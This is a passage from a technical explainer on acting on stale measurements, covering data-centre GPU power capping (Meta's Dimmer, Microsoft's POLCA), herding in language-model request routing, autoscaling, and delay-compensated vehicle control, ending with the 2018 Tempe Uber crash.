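A one-minute window would be fast enough if the switchboard was already busy, but if the load started at 60 per cent, detection would take 38 of the 45 seconds available, and a slow reading could take up most of the rest. A seven-second window contains no old values after seven samples, so detection takes at most seven seconds whatever the earlier load. Meta chose seven seconds by experiment, and the breaker tolerances suggest that somewhat shorter or longer windows would also have been safe. The window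 has to be longer than harmless spikes and much shorter than the time the breaker takes to trip.

### Where Dimmer could still fail

The calculation assumes a new measurement every second, but Ardestani and colleagues also write that Meta's polling system reads critical equipment at most once every three seconds. They don't reconcile the two figures. Dimmer may repeat each value until the next one arrives, in which case its seven-second average would contain only two or three separate measurements.

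This would make little difference to how Dimmer handles the sustained jump. Detection would take up to four seconds instead of two, and the slowest readings take about 4.5 seconds to arrive, so the first cuts would still come within ten seconds. The spike would fall between readings two times out of three. In the remaining cases, Dimmer would count it as three seconds long, the average would reach 107 per cent, and the GPUs would lose power unnecessarily. This error would reduce performance but would not endanger the breaker.

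The average can also cause Dimmer to cut power by the wrong amount. The published algorithm bases the cut on the gap between the current reading and the limit. Two seconds after the jump, the seven-second average is only 1.6 points above the threshold, while the true draw is 23 points above it, so a first cut based on the average would be far too small. Dimmer would have to cut again as the average rose, and it might then cut too much, because the average stays high for some seconds after the draw has fallen. With 45 seconds available, there is time for several corrections.

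Meta tested Dimmer by lowering a device's limit by 22 per cent and running a heavy, high-priority load downstream of it for one minute. Dimmer reduced the GPUs running lower-priority jobs to their minimum power limit, and the average power of those servers fell by about 7 per cent. When the cap expired, Dimmer restored their normal limit of 1,020 W. The test shows that Dimmer reacts and recovers, but not that it could bring a device down from 120 per cent of its limit to 97 per cent, which would require cutting the device's total draw by 19 per cent.

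The program could also crash or lose contact with the servers, so Meta added a *fallback*, an action to take when a signal is too old to rely on. Dimmer regularly sends each server a "heartbeat" message. If the messages stop, the server returns to a preset power limit that is low enough to be safe across the whole cluster without central control.

A heartbeat proves only that the controller is running. If a meter froze at 90 per cent, Dimmer could keep sending heartbeats while working from a false reading. To cover that failure, Dimmer would also have to check the age of its readings and stop the heartbeat when they became too old.

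### Power swings that are too fast for the readings

A seven-second average also misses the rapid power swings that training causes. The GPUs in a large training job alternate in step between computing and exchanging results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power drops by 80 per cent within milliseconds during an exchange. Across a cluster, these drops add up to swings that can destabilise the grid and may damage power equipment, even when the average draw is well within the cluster's limits.

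One way to smooth the power swings is to run filler calculations on the GPUs whenever the real work pauses. Meta considered having the training software signal each pause, but this would have required extensive changes to PyTorch, the software library the training runs on. It also considered starting the filler when power readings dropped, but rejected this because the readings' time resolution was too low.

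Suppose each exchange lasts half a second, and the monitoring software receives a one-second average every three seconds. Most dips would fall between the readings. Even if a reading included one, the exchange would be over before the filler started. The filler would then add to the power drawn by the resumed training work, making the peak higher than if Meta had done nothing.

Meta instead runs the filler all the time. It can draw nearly 800 W per GPU, and it uses only data in the processor's registers, so it takes no space in the GPU's memory or cache. The filler also times its own instructions. When they slow down, the training job probably needs the same part of the chip, so the filler stops using that part. This is still feedback control, but the measurement comes from the same chip and is much more recent than a power reading that has passed through a rack meter and a polling system.

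In a training run that spanned the data centre, the filler removed the power pulses caused by training and reduced performance by less than 3 per cent. That figure doesn't include the wasted electricity. If all 83,000 GPUs ran the filler at full strength at once, it would draw about 66 MW.

Hardware can also smooth the swings without waiting for a software reading. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply with a battery in each rack, which spreads a power change that takes a few milliseconds over thirty seconds or more. According to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power systems, software smoothing is a useful first layer but is generally too slow to handle the power imbalance after a grid fault or to suppress resonances between power converters.

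### POLCA and the forty-second delay

Dimmer can wait until 97 per cent because Meta's servers apply a new limit in under a second. A few years earlier, Microsoft had to plan for much slower controls. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) describes POLCA, a system from the time of the A100 for fitting more servers into clusters that answer users' requests to language models.

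GPUs had a control interface that worked within milliseconds, but the cloud provider could not use it because it belonged to the customers' virtual machines. The provider's separate management channel took up to 40 seconds to apply a limit and sometimes failed without reporting an error. The backup power supplies required a response within ten seconds. An emergency brake took effect within five seconds, but it slowed every GPU almost to a halt.

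POLCA allows for the delay by cutting power before the cluster reaches its limit. In records from a production cluster, power never rose by more than 11.8 per cent in 40 seconds. POLCA therefore starts its strongest ordinary cuts at 89 per cent of capacity, so that a rise of that size during the delay would bring the cluster roughly to its limit. If the 11.8 per cent is a share of total capacity, as the wording for training clusters suggests, such a rise would take the cluster to 100.8 per cent. The threshold therefore leaves no margin, and the emergency brake has to handle any larger rise.

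At a lower threshold of 80 per cent, POLCA slows only low-priority work. It lifts each restriction once power is five percentage points below the corresponding threshold, which keeps the restriction from repeatedly switching on and off.

Patel and colleagues tested the design in a simulation based on a six-week power record from 2023. The design allowed 30 per cent more servers without using the brake. They also tried thresholds of 85 and 95 per cent, which slowed the work less but were much more likely to require the brake. They expected new models to change the pattern of power use and planned to update the thresholds from new records.

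The same approach would not work for training. In Microsoft's training clusters, power changed by up to 37.5 per cent of capacity within two seconds, and the cluster's power readings arrived two seconds late. Allowing for that delay alone would require a threshold of 62.5 per cent, but the training clusters regularly peaked at 97 per cent.

The 40-second figure describes a particular management channel on older servers. In *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation for Inference*, Jiang, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) move power between AMD MI300X GPUs in a single server and allow a few hundred milliseconds for a new cap to take effect. They use the server's own software interface, so this delay is not directly comparable with that of POLCA's external channel. Their program keeps total power within the budget despite the delay by lowering the limit on one GPU, waiting until the power has fallen,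 and only then raising the limit on another.

A slow response matters less when power barely changes. POLCA lowered clock speeds instead of setting power caps, because a cap reacts only after power has exceeded it, and power spiked at the start of each request. Many operators now process the prompt on one group of GPUs and generate the answer on another. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, point out that the second group draws steady power, without the spikes that a cap would react to too late. On their B200 server, capping the power of those GPUs saved more energy per token than fixing their clock speeds.

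### Grid operators' view of data centres

Data-centre loads can also change faster than grid operators can react. The electricity grid must match generation to demand from moment to moment, and a large mismatch pushes its frequency away from the normal value. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets grid reliability standards. Its voluntary guideline *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) warns that large loads can change by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

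When a fault on a power line causes a brief dip in voltage, data centres may suddenly disconnect and switch to their backup supplies, leaving the grid with more generation than it needs. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that NERC issued its highest level of alert in May 2026, after events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load disappeared within seconds. On 22 July, a line fault in Northern Virginia led data centres to take about 3,000 MW off the grid. The grid's frequency rose rapidly as a result, according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*, an article for the regional body Texas RE.

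A fault can also reduce demand far from where it occurs. If several data centres share one computing job and a voltage dip interrupts it at one site, demand may fall at all of them together. NERC notes that this effect is not yet well documented. Operators near the other sites would see a sudden drop in demand with no local fault to explain it.

NERC describes a "visibility gap" and wants data centres to send grid operators real-time power and voltage measurements. It also recommends high-speed recorders at each site, mainly to analyse disturbances afterwards and check planners' computer models. Many of those models use time steps of an hour or a minute, so they miss swings within a minute.

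Better measurements would help operators follow a ramp that lasts several minutes, but they would help much less when a load disappears in seconds, because a person still has to notice the change, decide what to do and contact a power station. For such events, NERC recommends that data centres forecast their demand from five minutes to seven days ahead and announce large planned changes. It also recommends that grid operators plan their reserves for the largest drop they expect.

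## Routing language-model requests on old load data

When Dimmer and POLCA set power limits, the effect appears in the next few readings. A busy language-model service may make hundreds of decisions between two readings. It runs copies of a model on many servers, and a program called a router picks a server for each request, often the one with the fewest requests waiting. If the router uses the same outdated load figures for every request, it can send them all to the same server, which is known as *herding*.

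### Ten servers and a ten-second refresh

Suppose ten servers can each process 12 requests a second, and 100 requests arrive every second, so a sixth of the cluster's capacity is spare. The load figures refresh every ten seconds, and the router always picks the server with the shortest reported queue.

Server A is empty when the load figures refresh, so the router sends it all 1,000 requests that arrive in the next ten seconds. A clears 120 of them by the next refresh and needs another 73 seconds to clear the remaining 880. The other nine servers finish the work they had and then sit idle. The new figures show A as the fullest server, so the router switches to server B, which ends up 880 behind as well.

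Each server is overloaded in turn, and the average request waits about 37 seconds. If the router picked servers at random instead, each server would get about ten requests a second. With randomly timed arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, the average request would finish in 1/(12 − 10) = 0.5 seconds.

The load figures were exact at each refresh, but the router's own decisions then made them inaccurate. A delayed controller similarly overcorrects when it doesn't account for its recent corrections.

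### The bulletin-board model

The standard analysis of this problem dates from the late 1990s. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher models a bulletin board that shows the queue length at every server and updates every T units of time, where one unit is the average time a server needs for one task. Tasks arrive at random at an average rate of λ per server, with λ below 1 so that the servers can keep up overall.

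Between updates, the true queue lengths drift from the posted ones. Mitzenmacher tracks the share of servers with each combination of posted and true length, using differential equations for how these shares change as tasks arrive and finish. At each update, the posted lengths change to match the true ones. In his experiments, the system always settled into a cycle that repeated with every update, though he had no proof that it always would.

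The choice of strategy determines how many tasks a server with a short posted queue receives. Let b be the share of servers that the board shows as empty. If every task goes to one of these, each of them receives tasks at the rate

λ / b

If each task instead picks two servers at random and joins the one with the shorter posted queue, the rate is

λ(1 − (1 − b)²) / b = λ(2 − b)

because 1 − (1 − b)² is the chance that at least one of the two looks empty.

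With λ = 0.9 and one server in twenty shown as empty, the first strategy sends each of those servers 18 tasks in the time it takes to serve one, while the second sends fewer than two. With two choices, no server receives tasks at more than twice the average rate, however few servers look empty. If the cluster is less than half busy, even the server receiving the most tasks can therefore keep up on average, no matter how old the board is.

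With three choices, the cap is three times the average rate. This helps explain why, to Mitzenmacher's surprise, two choices did better than three over a wide range of update intervals, even though three choices use more information.

He simulated 100 servers at λ = 0.9, where random choice gives an average time of 10 units. When the load figures for every task were exactly 1 unit old, tasks took 3.2 units on average with two choices. This rose to 4.9 units with figures 5 units old and 6.7 with figures 10 units old. Joining the shortest posted queue was best when the board was current, but even a small delay made it worse than random choice. If the board is old enough, two choices also does worse than random choice.

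The ten-server example is in that range. Its servers take a twelfth of a second per request, so a ten-second refresh gives T = 120. With two choices, the server that looked emptiest gets 20 requests a second and falls about 80 requests behind instead of 880. The average wait is roughly 1.5 seconds, far shorter than 37 seconds but still about three times as long as with random choice. With a refresh every half second (T = 6), two choices would very likely be the fastest of the three.

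Mitzenmacher models identical servers and tasks that are simpler than language-model requests, whose length the router doesn't know in advance. *Load Balancing Policies in Heterogeneous Systems* (2025) extends the theory to servers of different speeds and warns against relying heavily on the shortest queue when load data is stale. Even with two choices, many schedulers with similarly stale data can converge on the same few servers if the sets they sample overlap heavily, according to *Dodoor* (2025), a paper on data-centre scheduling.

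### Other ways to prevent herding

Randomness can also come from the age of the data. Mitzenmacher tried giving each task load figures of its own random age, with the average age still T. All the strategies, including joining the shortest queue, did much better because tasks that arrived together used different figures. Having each server update one shared board at its own random times didn't help much, since every task still used the same board.

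A central router can also correct the board between refreshes by adding one to a server's posted count each time it sends that server a task. Completed tasks are removed from the count at the next refresh. In the ten-server example, this would spread the 1,000 requests almost evenly. Mitzenmacher reports that TranSend, an early network service, used essentially this method to stop rapid swings in its queues. The method works if all requests pass through one router, but several routers would have to share their counts.

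*Lodestar* (Lim, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method in a router for language models. All requests and answers pass through its gateway, so the gateway can count the tokens (word fragments) in progress at each server without querying the server. It fetches the remaining figures, such as queue lengths and memory use, every 100 ms. The researchers left out measures of how busy the GPU is because these are averages over a sampling window. One window may contain mostly prompt processing and the next mostly text generation, so the average fluctuates even under a steady load.

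*SkyWalker* (2025) keeps requests at the router until a server has none waiting. The router then doesn't have to predict which queue will be shortest, and requests from a sudden burst wait in one place, where any free server can take them. A server may still be idle for a moment because the signal that it is free takes time to reach the router.

Random choice is already used in practice. *Position* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of language-model serving, lists two-choice routing as one of five policies in the router for vLLM, a widely used serving program.

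Some clients that choose their own servers may have a reason to ignore the recommended policy. In Mitzenmacher's simulations with load figures 1 time unit old, the 1 per cent of tasks that joined the queue posted as shortest took 2.2 units on average, while those that kept to two choices took 3.2. When the figures were 10 units old and a quarter of tasks joined the queue posted as shortest, those tasks took 10.9 units and the others 8.2, and the average for all tasks rose from 6.7 to 8.9.

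### A test with delayed telemetry

Kabir, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *INFRAMIND*, tested the effect of old load data on real language models. Their program divides work among five models of different sizes on two GPUs. Several AI agents cooperate on each task. Before each agent's call, the program chooses a model and how much reasoning to request, based partly on each model's queue length, latency and memory use.

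The researchers delayed these readings by up to ten seconds. For each delay, they ran 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at 100 questions a minute with a deadline of 300 seconds.

| Delay | Finished on time | Correct | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 55.0% | 57.8% | 373 s |
| 1 s | 57.0% | 60.4% | 362 s |
| 5 s | 57.8% | 59.2% | 351 s |
| 10 s | 56.6% | 58.8% | 352 s |

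The delays caused no visible harm, and the slightly better results with old data are probably due to chance. Assuming the tasks are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change from no delay to a ten-second delay runs from about −5 to +8 percentage points. A large drop is therefore very unlikely, but the test could have missed a loss of three or four points.

The program still needed load data. When Kabir and colleagues removed the telemetry and retrained the program, only 37.4 per cent of tasks finished on time.

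A more likely explanation is that the queues changed slowly. Ten seconds is only about 3 per cent of the mean time per task. At 100 a minute, all 500 questions arrive within about five minutes, which is less time than the average question took to finish. The queues must have been long for much of the run, and a queue that takes minutes to clear changes little in ten seconds. In the ten-server example, by contrast, a queue can grow from nothing to 880 in ten seconds.

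INFRAMIND also has some built-in protection against herding. It chooses at random, with better options given a higher probability, so calls based on the same reading don't all go to the same model. The test can't show how much this contributed. Running a version that always takes the top-ranked option under the same delays would separate the two effects.

Longer delays or faster tasks would be a harder test. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, INFRAMIND's mean time per task at the same arrival rate was 33 seconds, so a ten-second delay would be almost a third of that time. Kabir and colleagues limit their conclusion to the load and queue behaviour they measured.

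### Bursts of requests on real servers

Evidence that herding harms language-model services is less direct. *Astrolabe* (Da and Kalyvianaki, 2025) describes a scheduler that gets a predicted latency for each request from two randomly chosen servers and picks the one with the shorter prediction. Da and Kalyvianaki compared it with a scheduler that ranks all servers by memory use, on a cluster of 12 GPUs. When they changed the arrivals from nearly regular to very bursty at the same average rate, mean latency rose by about 13 per cent with Astrolabe and 22 per cent with the other scheduler.

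Da and Kalyvianaki attribute the difference to less herding, but the rival also measures load differently, and they did not vary the age of the data. A closer comparison is with a version of Astrolabe that queries all 12 servers. This version had higher latency than those that sampled servers at random, but it handled practically the same load before exceeding its latency target (31.7 requests a second, compared with 31.6). Its predictions were fresh, so herding could occur only among requests that arrived within about one network round trip of each other.

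Ignoring load data this fresh makes users wait much longer. At 28 requests a second, they waited an average of 2.3 seconds for the first token under purely random routing and 0.09 seconds under Astrolabe. A router should therefore fall back on random choice only once its load data is too old to be useful.

The researchers also added large random errors to Astrolabe's predictions, and mean latency rose by at most 6.3 per cent. This is weak evidence about the effect of old data, because the random errors differed from one prediction to the next and so scattered requests across servers. A stale reading gives the same wrong ranking to every request that uses it.

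### Starting new servers too late

Old metrics can also cause overload when an autoscaler, a program that starts more servers as demand rises, relies on them. *InferScale* (2026) describes a test on a small inference service whose load jumped from 20 to 120 requests a second. The autoscaler reacted, but the service missed its latency target in 60 of the burst's 61 seconds. Six servers running from the start met the target.

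Each new server took 45 seconds to start, so even an autoscaler that detected the burst immediately would have had no extra capacity until then. Slow metrics and decisions can therefore explain at most about 15 of the 60 missed seconds.

*Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) reports a similar result in simulations of language-model services. Forecasting demand as far ahead as the start-up delay produced most of the improvement, while more complex forecasting methods added little or made the results worse.

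Fresher metrics may still help. *AIBrix* (2025) is a system for running language models on clusters where new servers take two to three minutes to start. Its autoscaler collects metrics directly instead of through a slower standard route. The number of servers oscillated 33 per cent less than with the standard autoscaler, but AIBrix also uses different scaling algorithms, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from fresher data.

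A router can also send requests to a failing service because its last reading was good. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026), an industrial report on choosing between outside providers, recommends storing a timestamp with every metric and setting an expiry time. It also notes that a router receives less data about a provider once it stops sending requests there. Without occasional test requests, the router could keep avoiding a provider that has recovered because its last reading was bad.

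Some routing errors are minor enough to ignore. In *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026), each machine keeps a slightly outdated list of which prompts the others have partly processed and stored. If a machine has deleted the stored work by the time a matching request arrives, it processes that part of the prompt again, so the answer is slower but still correct.

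## Vehicles that act on delayed perception

A vehicle that acts on an old position can hit something, which is more serious than the longer wait caused by an old load figure. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers 6 metres in 0.3 seconds, so if its controller treats a 0.3-second-old position as current, it will be off by 6 metres, more than the length of most cars.

Most of this error is easy to remove, because the controller usually has a speed as well as a position. It can multiply the speed by the age of the reading and add the result to the old position. The remaining error comes from changes in speed or direction since the reading. If the acceleration has stayed below a limit b, this error is at most ba²/2, where a is the age of the reading. With a limit of 5 m/s² and an age of 0.3 seconds, that is about 0.2 metres.

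| Age of the reading | Error at 20 m/s without prediction | Largest error with prediction, up to 5 m/s² | Largest error with prediction, up to 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 0.03 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.3 s | 6 m | 0.23 m | 0.36 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 2.5 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 40 m | 10 m | 16 m |

The last column is closer to emergency braking on a dry road. The error after prediction grows with the square of the reading's age, so prediction works very well for a few tenths of a second but much less well after two seconds. Once the possible error exceeds the free space around the vehicle, the vehicle has to slow down because the reading has in effect expired, as a language model's approval can.

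The speed must also be accurate. An error of 0.5 m/s adds 0.15 metres to the position error after 0.3 seconds. A sensor that measures only positions needs at least two of them to calculate a speed. If the two are taken 0.1 seconds apart and each is off by up to 5 centimetres, the speed can be off by 1 m/s. Using a longer history of positions reduces this noise, but the resulting speed is an average over the recent past.

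### Adding the commands sent since the reading

A car can predict its own motion better than that, because its controller knows what it has told the brakes and the motor to do. Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei (2025), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints*, write the general method for a system that moves in discrete time steps:

x(k) = A^τ x(k − τ) + Σ A^t B u(k − t − 1) + Σ A^t w(k − t − 1)

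Both sums run from t = 0 to τ − 1. Here x is the state (for a car, its position and speed), τ is the age of the reading in steps, u is a command and w is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. The matrix A describes how the state changes in one step without commands or disturbances, and B describes the effect of a command. The controller can calculate the first two terms. It can't calculate the third, but it can bound it if the disturbances have a known maximum size.

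Suppose a car's controller works in steps of 0.1 seconds, and a reading from three steps ago puts the car at 0 metres with a speed of 20 m/s. The controller commanded no braking in the first step and 4 m/s² in the next two. The car moves 2 metres in the first step, 1.98 in the second and 1.94 in the third, so it is now at 5.92 metres and travelling at 19.2 m/s. Assuming constant speed would have given 6 metres. If slopes and wind can change the car's acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s², the calculated position of 5.92 metres is correct to within about 2 centimetres.

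The matrix A also determines whether the prediction error levels off, as with the water tank, or keeps growing, as with the balanced pole. Suppose a system has a single state and a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step. If the state would halve each step without disturbances, the error never exceeds 0.2. If it would grow by half each step, the error can reach 0.48 after three steps and 2.1 after six. Akbarzadeh and colleagues accordingly find that systems like the pole tolerate much less delay and data loss.

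The controller doesn't know other road users' commands, so it has to treat their braking and steering as disturbances, and the larger errors in the table apply again. A car that combines several sensors also has to project each reading forward by that reading's age.

A controller trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, needs the same information. If its only input is an old position, it can't tell whether the vehicle has since stood still or moved several metres. Giving it the last reading and every later command removes this ambiguity, except for the effects of disturbances.

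### Staying inside a safe set

A good prediction doesn't prevent a collision unless the controller uses it to restrict what the vehicle may do. One way to do this is a *control barrier function*, a rule that keeps a system inside a set of safe states. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive or zero when the system is safe and negative when it is not. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the rule for one time step as

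h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) h(current state)

with λ between 0 and 1. Each step may use up at most a fraction λ of the remaining margin. A system that starts with a positive margin therefore never reaches zero.

The rule can fail if the state reading is out of date. Suppose a delivery robot starts 10 metres from a line it must not cross, with h as its distance to the line and λ = 0.2. Each second, it moves forward by a fifth of the distance it reads. With current readings, it is 8 metres from the line after one second, 6.4 after two and 2.6 after six. With readings that are three seconds old, it moves 2 metres in each of the first four seconds because the reading is still 10 metres. It is 0.4 metres from the line after five seconds and 0.8 metres past it after six.

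The robot can prevent this by subtracting its own recent moves from the old distance, which restores the safe sequence exactly. If the prediction always overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres, the robot creeps up to the line and ends at most 0.3 metres past it. Moving the line back by 0.3 metres in the controller's calculations prevents this overshoot but leaves the robot less usable space.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) proves a more general version of this result for commands that take time to have an effect. If the prediction error is small enough, the system stays in the safe set. If the error is larger, the system stays within a neighbourhood of that set, and the size of the neighbourhood depends on the error. When commands are late, unlike when readings are late, nothing the controller does now can change what happens before the new command takes effect,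 so the commands already sent must keep the system safe until then.

The two delays add up. If the reading of a nearby car's position is 0.3 seconds old and the vehicle's own brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, the controller has to predict where the other car will be half a second after the reading. With an acceleration limit of 5 m/s², the possible error in the predicted position rises from 0.23 to 0.63 metres.

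### When readings and commands go missing

Akbarzadeh and colleagues address controllers that communicate with their sensors and motors over a wireless network, where messages can be delayed or lost. If a reading doesn't arrive, the controller carries its previous estimate forward by one more step. If a command doesn't arrive, the motor repeats the previous one. Lost commands are harder to deal with because the controller receives no notice of the loss and computes its prediction as if the command had arrived, which introduces an undetected error.

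Their method puts the recent states, the controller's estimates, the commands sent and the commands carried out into one long list and treats the list as the state of a larger system. With a delay of three steps, a system with two states and two commands becomes one with 30 numbers. The researchers then look for a function of this list, called a *barrier certificate*, that is below a value η wherever the system may start and at least β wherever it is unsafe. On average, the function may rise by no more than a small amount c per step. It follows that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

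(η + cT) / β

because a quantity that is never negative and has a low average can only rarely be high.

They tested this on a simulated electrical circuit in which 93 per cent of readings and 90 per cent of commands arrived. With a delay of three steps, η = 0.0228, c = 0.0000763 and β = 0.3131, so the risk of entering the unsafe region within 100 steps is at most 9.7 per cent. None of the 20 simulated runs became unsafe. When the researchers raised the delay to four steps without redesigning the controller, the circuit entered the unsafe region. A designer therefore has to plan for the longest possible delay, since delays that vary around an average of three steps would sometimes reach four.

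The guarantee also weakens with time. For 1,000 steps, the same formula allows a risk of 32 per cent, and beyond about 3,800 steps it gives no guarantee. The true risk may be far lower, but 20 runs without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 14 per cent. A vehicle that takes ten readings a second would pass 3,800 steps in just over six minutes, so a guarantee of this strength would not cover an ordinary journey.

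### Keeping the worst recent value

Predicting a vehicle's motion also requires knowing how hard it can brake, and that can change during a journey. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, describe a safety controller for air taxis, small passenger aircraft that land vertically. A laser sensor under the aircraft reliably detects obstacles up to a certain distance D. The aircraft must therefore descend slowly enough to stop within D:

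D = vL + v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed of descent, L is the time from sensing to braking and b is the available deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before the aircraft starts to brake. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL

Wind, extra passengers and failing engines all reduce b. Bansal and colleagues estimate b continuously and use the lowest estimate from a sliding window of recent ones. If the design assumed the worst combination of these conditions at all times, the aircraft would always land slowly.

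Using the lowest estimate in the window is safer than using the average when conditions suddenly get worse. Suppose D is 30 metres, L is 0.3 seconds, and the window holds ten estimates taken one second apart. In calm conditions b is 4.25 m/s², and the aircraft may descend at 14.7 m/s. Then a gust reduces b to 2 m/s². With the next estimate, the lowest value in the window drops to 2, and the speed limit falls to 10.4 m/s. The average drops only to 4.0, which would still allow 14.4 m/s. At that speed the aircraft would need 56 metres to stop, nearly twice the distance at which it can reliably detect an obstacle.

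The drawback is slow recovery. Even a one-second gust leaves the low value in the window for ten seconds, and the aircraft descends slowly all that time. If gusts come every eight seconds, the limit never rises. Bansal and colleagues consider this suitable for disturbances that repeat at short intervals, since the next gust is likely to arrive soon. They also allow the window's length to change during flight.

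Another drawback of using the lowest value in a window is its sensitivity to noise. A longer window makes an average steadier but biases the lowest value further downward, because it contains more chances for an unusually low estimate. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², the lowest of ten will on average be 0.3 m/s² too low, and the lowest of a hundred 0.5 m/s² too low. Bansal and colleagues filter out fast noise before the estimates enter the window.

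Meta's power controller could use an average because a circuit breaker withstands a short overload. But even one second without proper braking is dangerous for an air taxi, because an obstacle may appear in that time. The worst value is a better choice than the average when even a brief lapse can cause harm and a false alarm only causes a delay.

Even the lowest value doesn't protect the aircraft completely. When the gust arrives, the speed limit drops at once, but the aircraft takes more than two seconds to slow from 14.7 to 10.4 m/s at 2 m/s². During that time it can't stop within 30 metres. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but argue that a collision would require an obstacle to appear at just that time, and that the sensor often detects obstacles from further away than the guaranteed distance.

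In simulations, the aircraft landed from a height of 100 metres in 34.2 per cent less time than with a fixed worst-case assumption, and it never hit an obstacle. The fixed assumption was a deceleration of 1.34 m/s², for strong wind, a full load and two failed engines. The aircraft could achieve about 4.25 m/s², so some of the gain came from the mild simulated conditions. The scenarios differed in where the obstacle was, so they don't show how well the window works in a sudden gust or how much time a slow recovery would add.

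### The average and peak age of vehicle messages

Vehicles can also learn one another's positions by radio. Each one broadcasts a short safety message up to ten times a second, and if two nearby vehicles transmit on the same channel at the same time, both messages may be lost. *Mode 0* (Jiang and Gu, 2026) simulated ten vehicles sharing five channels on a highway. Five sent safety messages and five sent ordinary data. Each vehicle transmitted once every 100 ms and did not resend lost messages.

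The paper compares two ways for a vehicle to choose a channel. Under an idealised version of the current standard, a vehicle listens for a channel that seems free and keeps it for 5 to 15 messages. In the proposed scheme, each vehicle chooses again for every message, using a program it has trained by reinforcement learning. The program rates each channel by the vehicle's own recent successes, which avoids the herding that a shared map of free channels could cause.

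| Age of a vehicle's safety information | Learned choice | Current standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 107 ms | 120 ms |
| 95th percentile | 180 ms | 237 ms |
| Typical peak | 385 ms | 841 ms |

In message periods, the means are 1.07 and 1.20. The typical peak is the longest gap in each 20-second run, averaged over the runs.

The means differ by 13 ms, in which a car at 20 m/s travels less than 0.3 metres. The difference is much larger at the peaks, when the car has travelled 7.7 metres since the last message under the learned scheme and 16.8 metres under the standard. Predicting the car's position by assuming constant speed reduces these largest errors to about 0.4 and 1.8 metres if the acceleration stays within 5 m/s², but the second error is still more than four times the first.

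The difference arises because the standard loses messages in streaks. Two vehicles that pick the same channel keep it for up to 15 messages and can collide every time. The standard delivered 89.7 per cent of safety messages. If losses had been independent and equally likely for every vehicle, the mean age would have been 1/0.897 = 1.11 periods and the longest gap in a run about three or four periods. The measured values were 1.20 and 8.4. Jiang and Gu also suspect repeated collisions, but they didn't test this directly.

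With only four vehicles on the five channels, the standard delivered 98 per cent of safety messages, above the 95 per cent that Jiang and Gu require. But the typical peak was still 470 ms, compared with 110 ms for the learned scheme. A delivery rate, like a mean age, shows little about whether several messages in a row were lost.

Jiang and Gu also tried reserving channels for safety messages. When five of seven channels were reserved for the five safety vehicles, the typical peak fell to 105 ms and nearly every safety message arrived, but the share of ordinary data that arrived fell from 98 to 68 per cent. With only five channels, reserving four made safety delivery worse than sharing all five, because two safety vehicles always had to use the same channel.

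The absolute figures depend on a simplified radio model. The simulation replayed a single traffic pattern and scored each message only at the nearest vehicle, and Jiang and Gu write that their comparison favors their own scheme overall. The size of the gap between the schemes' peaks is therefore uncertain. The gap between mean and peak within the standard scheme is less uncertain, because it results from vehicles keeping a bad channel for many messages.

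### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car approached at 45 miles per hour (20 m/s), and its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. News reports by Smart Cities Dive and Streetsblog (2019) give further details of those seconds.

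| Time before impact | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian | NTSB |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises that a collision is imminent | Smart Cities Dive |
| about 1 s | The operator looks back at the road | NTSB |
| 0.2 s | An alarm alerts the operator | Streetsblog |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left | NTSB |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (17 m/s) | NTSB |

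The system detected the pedestrian when the car was still about 100 metres away, which was early enough to stop, since braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 40 metres. The sensors continued to supply new positions until the crash, but the software repeatedly switched between labels for her, such as vehicle and bicycle. Smart Cities Dive includes "pedestrian" among the labels, but the NTSB found that the system never classified her as one.

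IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. When the label was "unknown", it treated her as stationary. This is compatible with the NTSB's statement that the system tracked her until the crash, since it could follow her current position without keeping her earlier ones.

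The prediction method described above needs a person's speed, which it calculates from earlier positions. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers about 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than the width of two lanes. A prediction that she would stay where she was could therefore place her outside the car's path until she was almost in front of it. Each position reading was recent, but the software had discarded the older ones that showed which way she was going. A tracker that keeps an object's path when its label changes would avoid this particular error.

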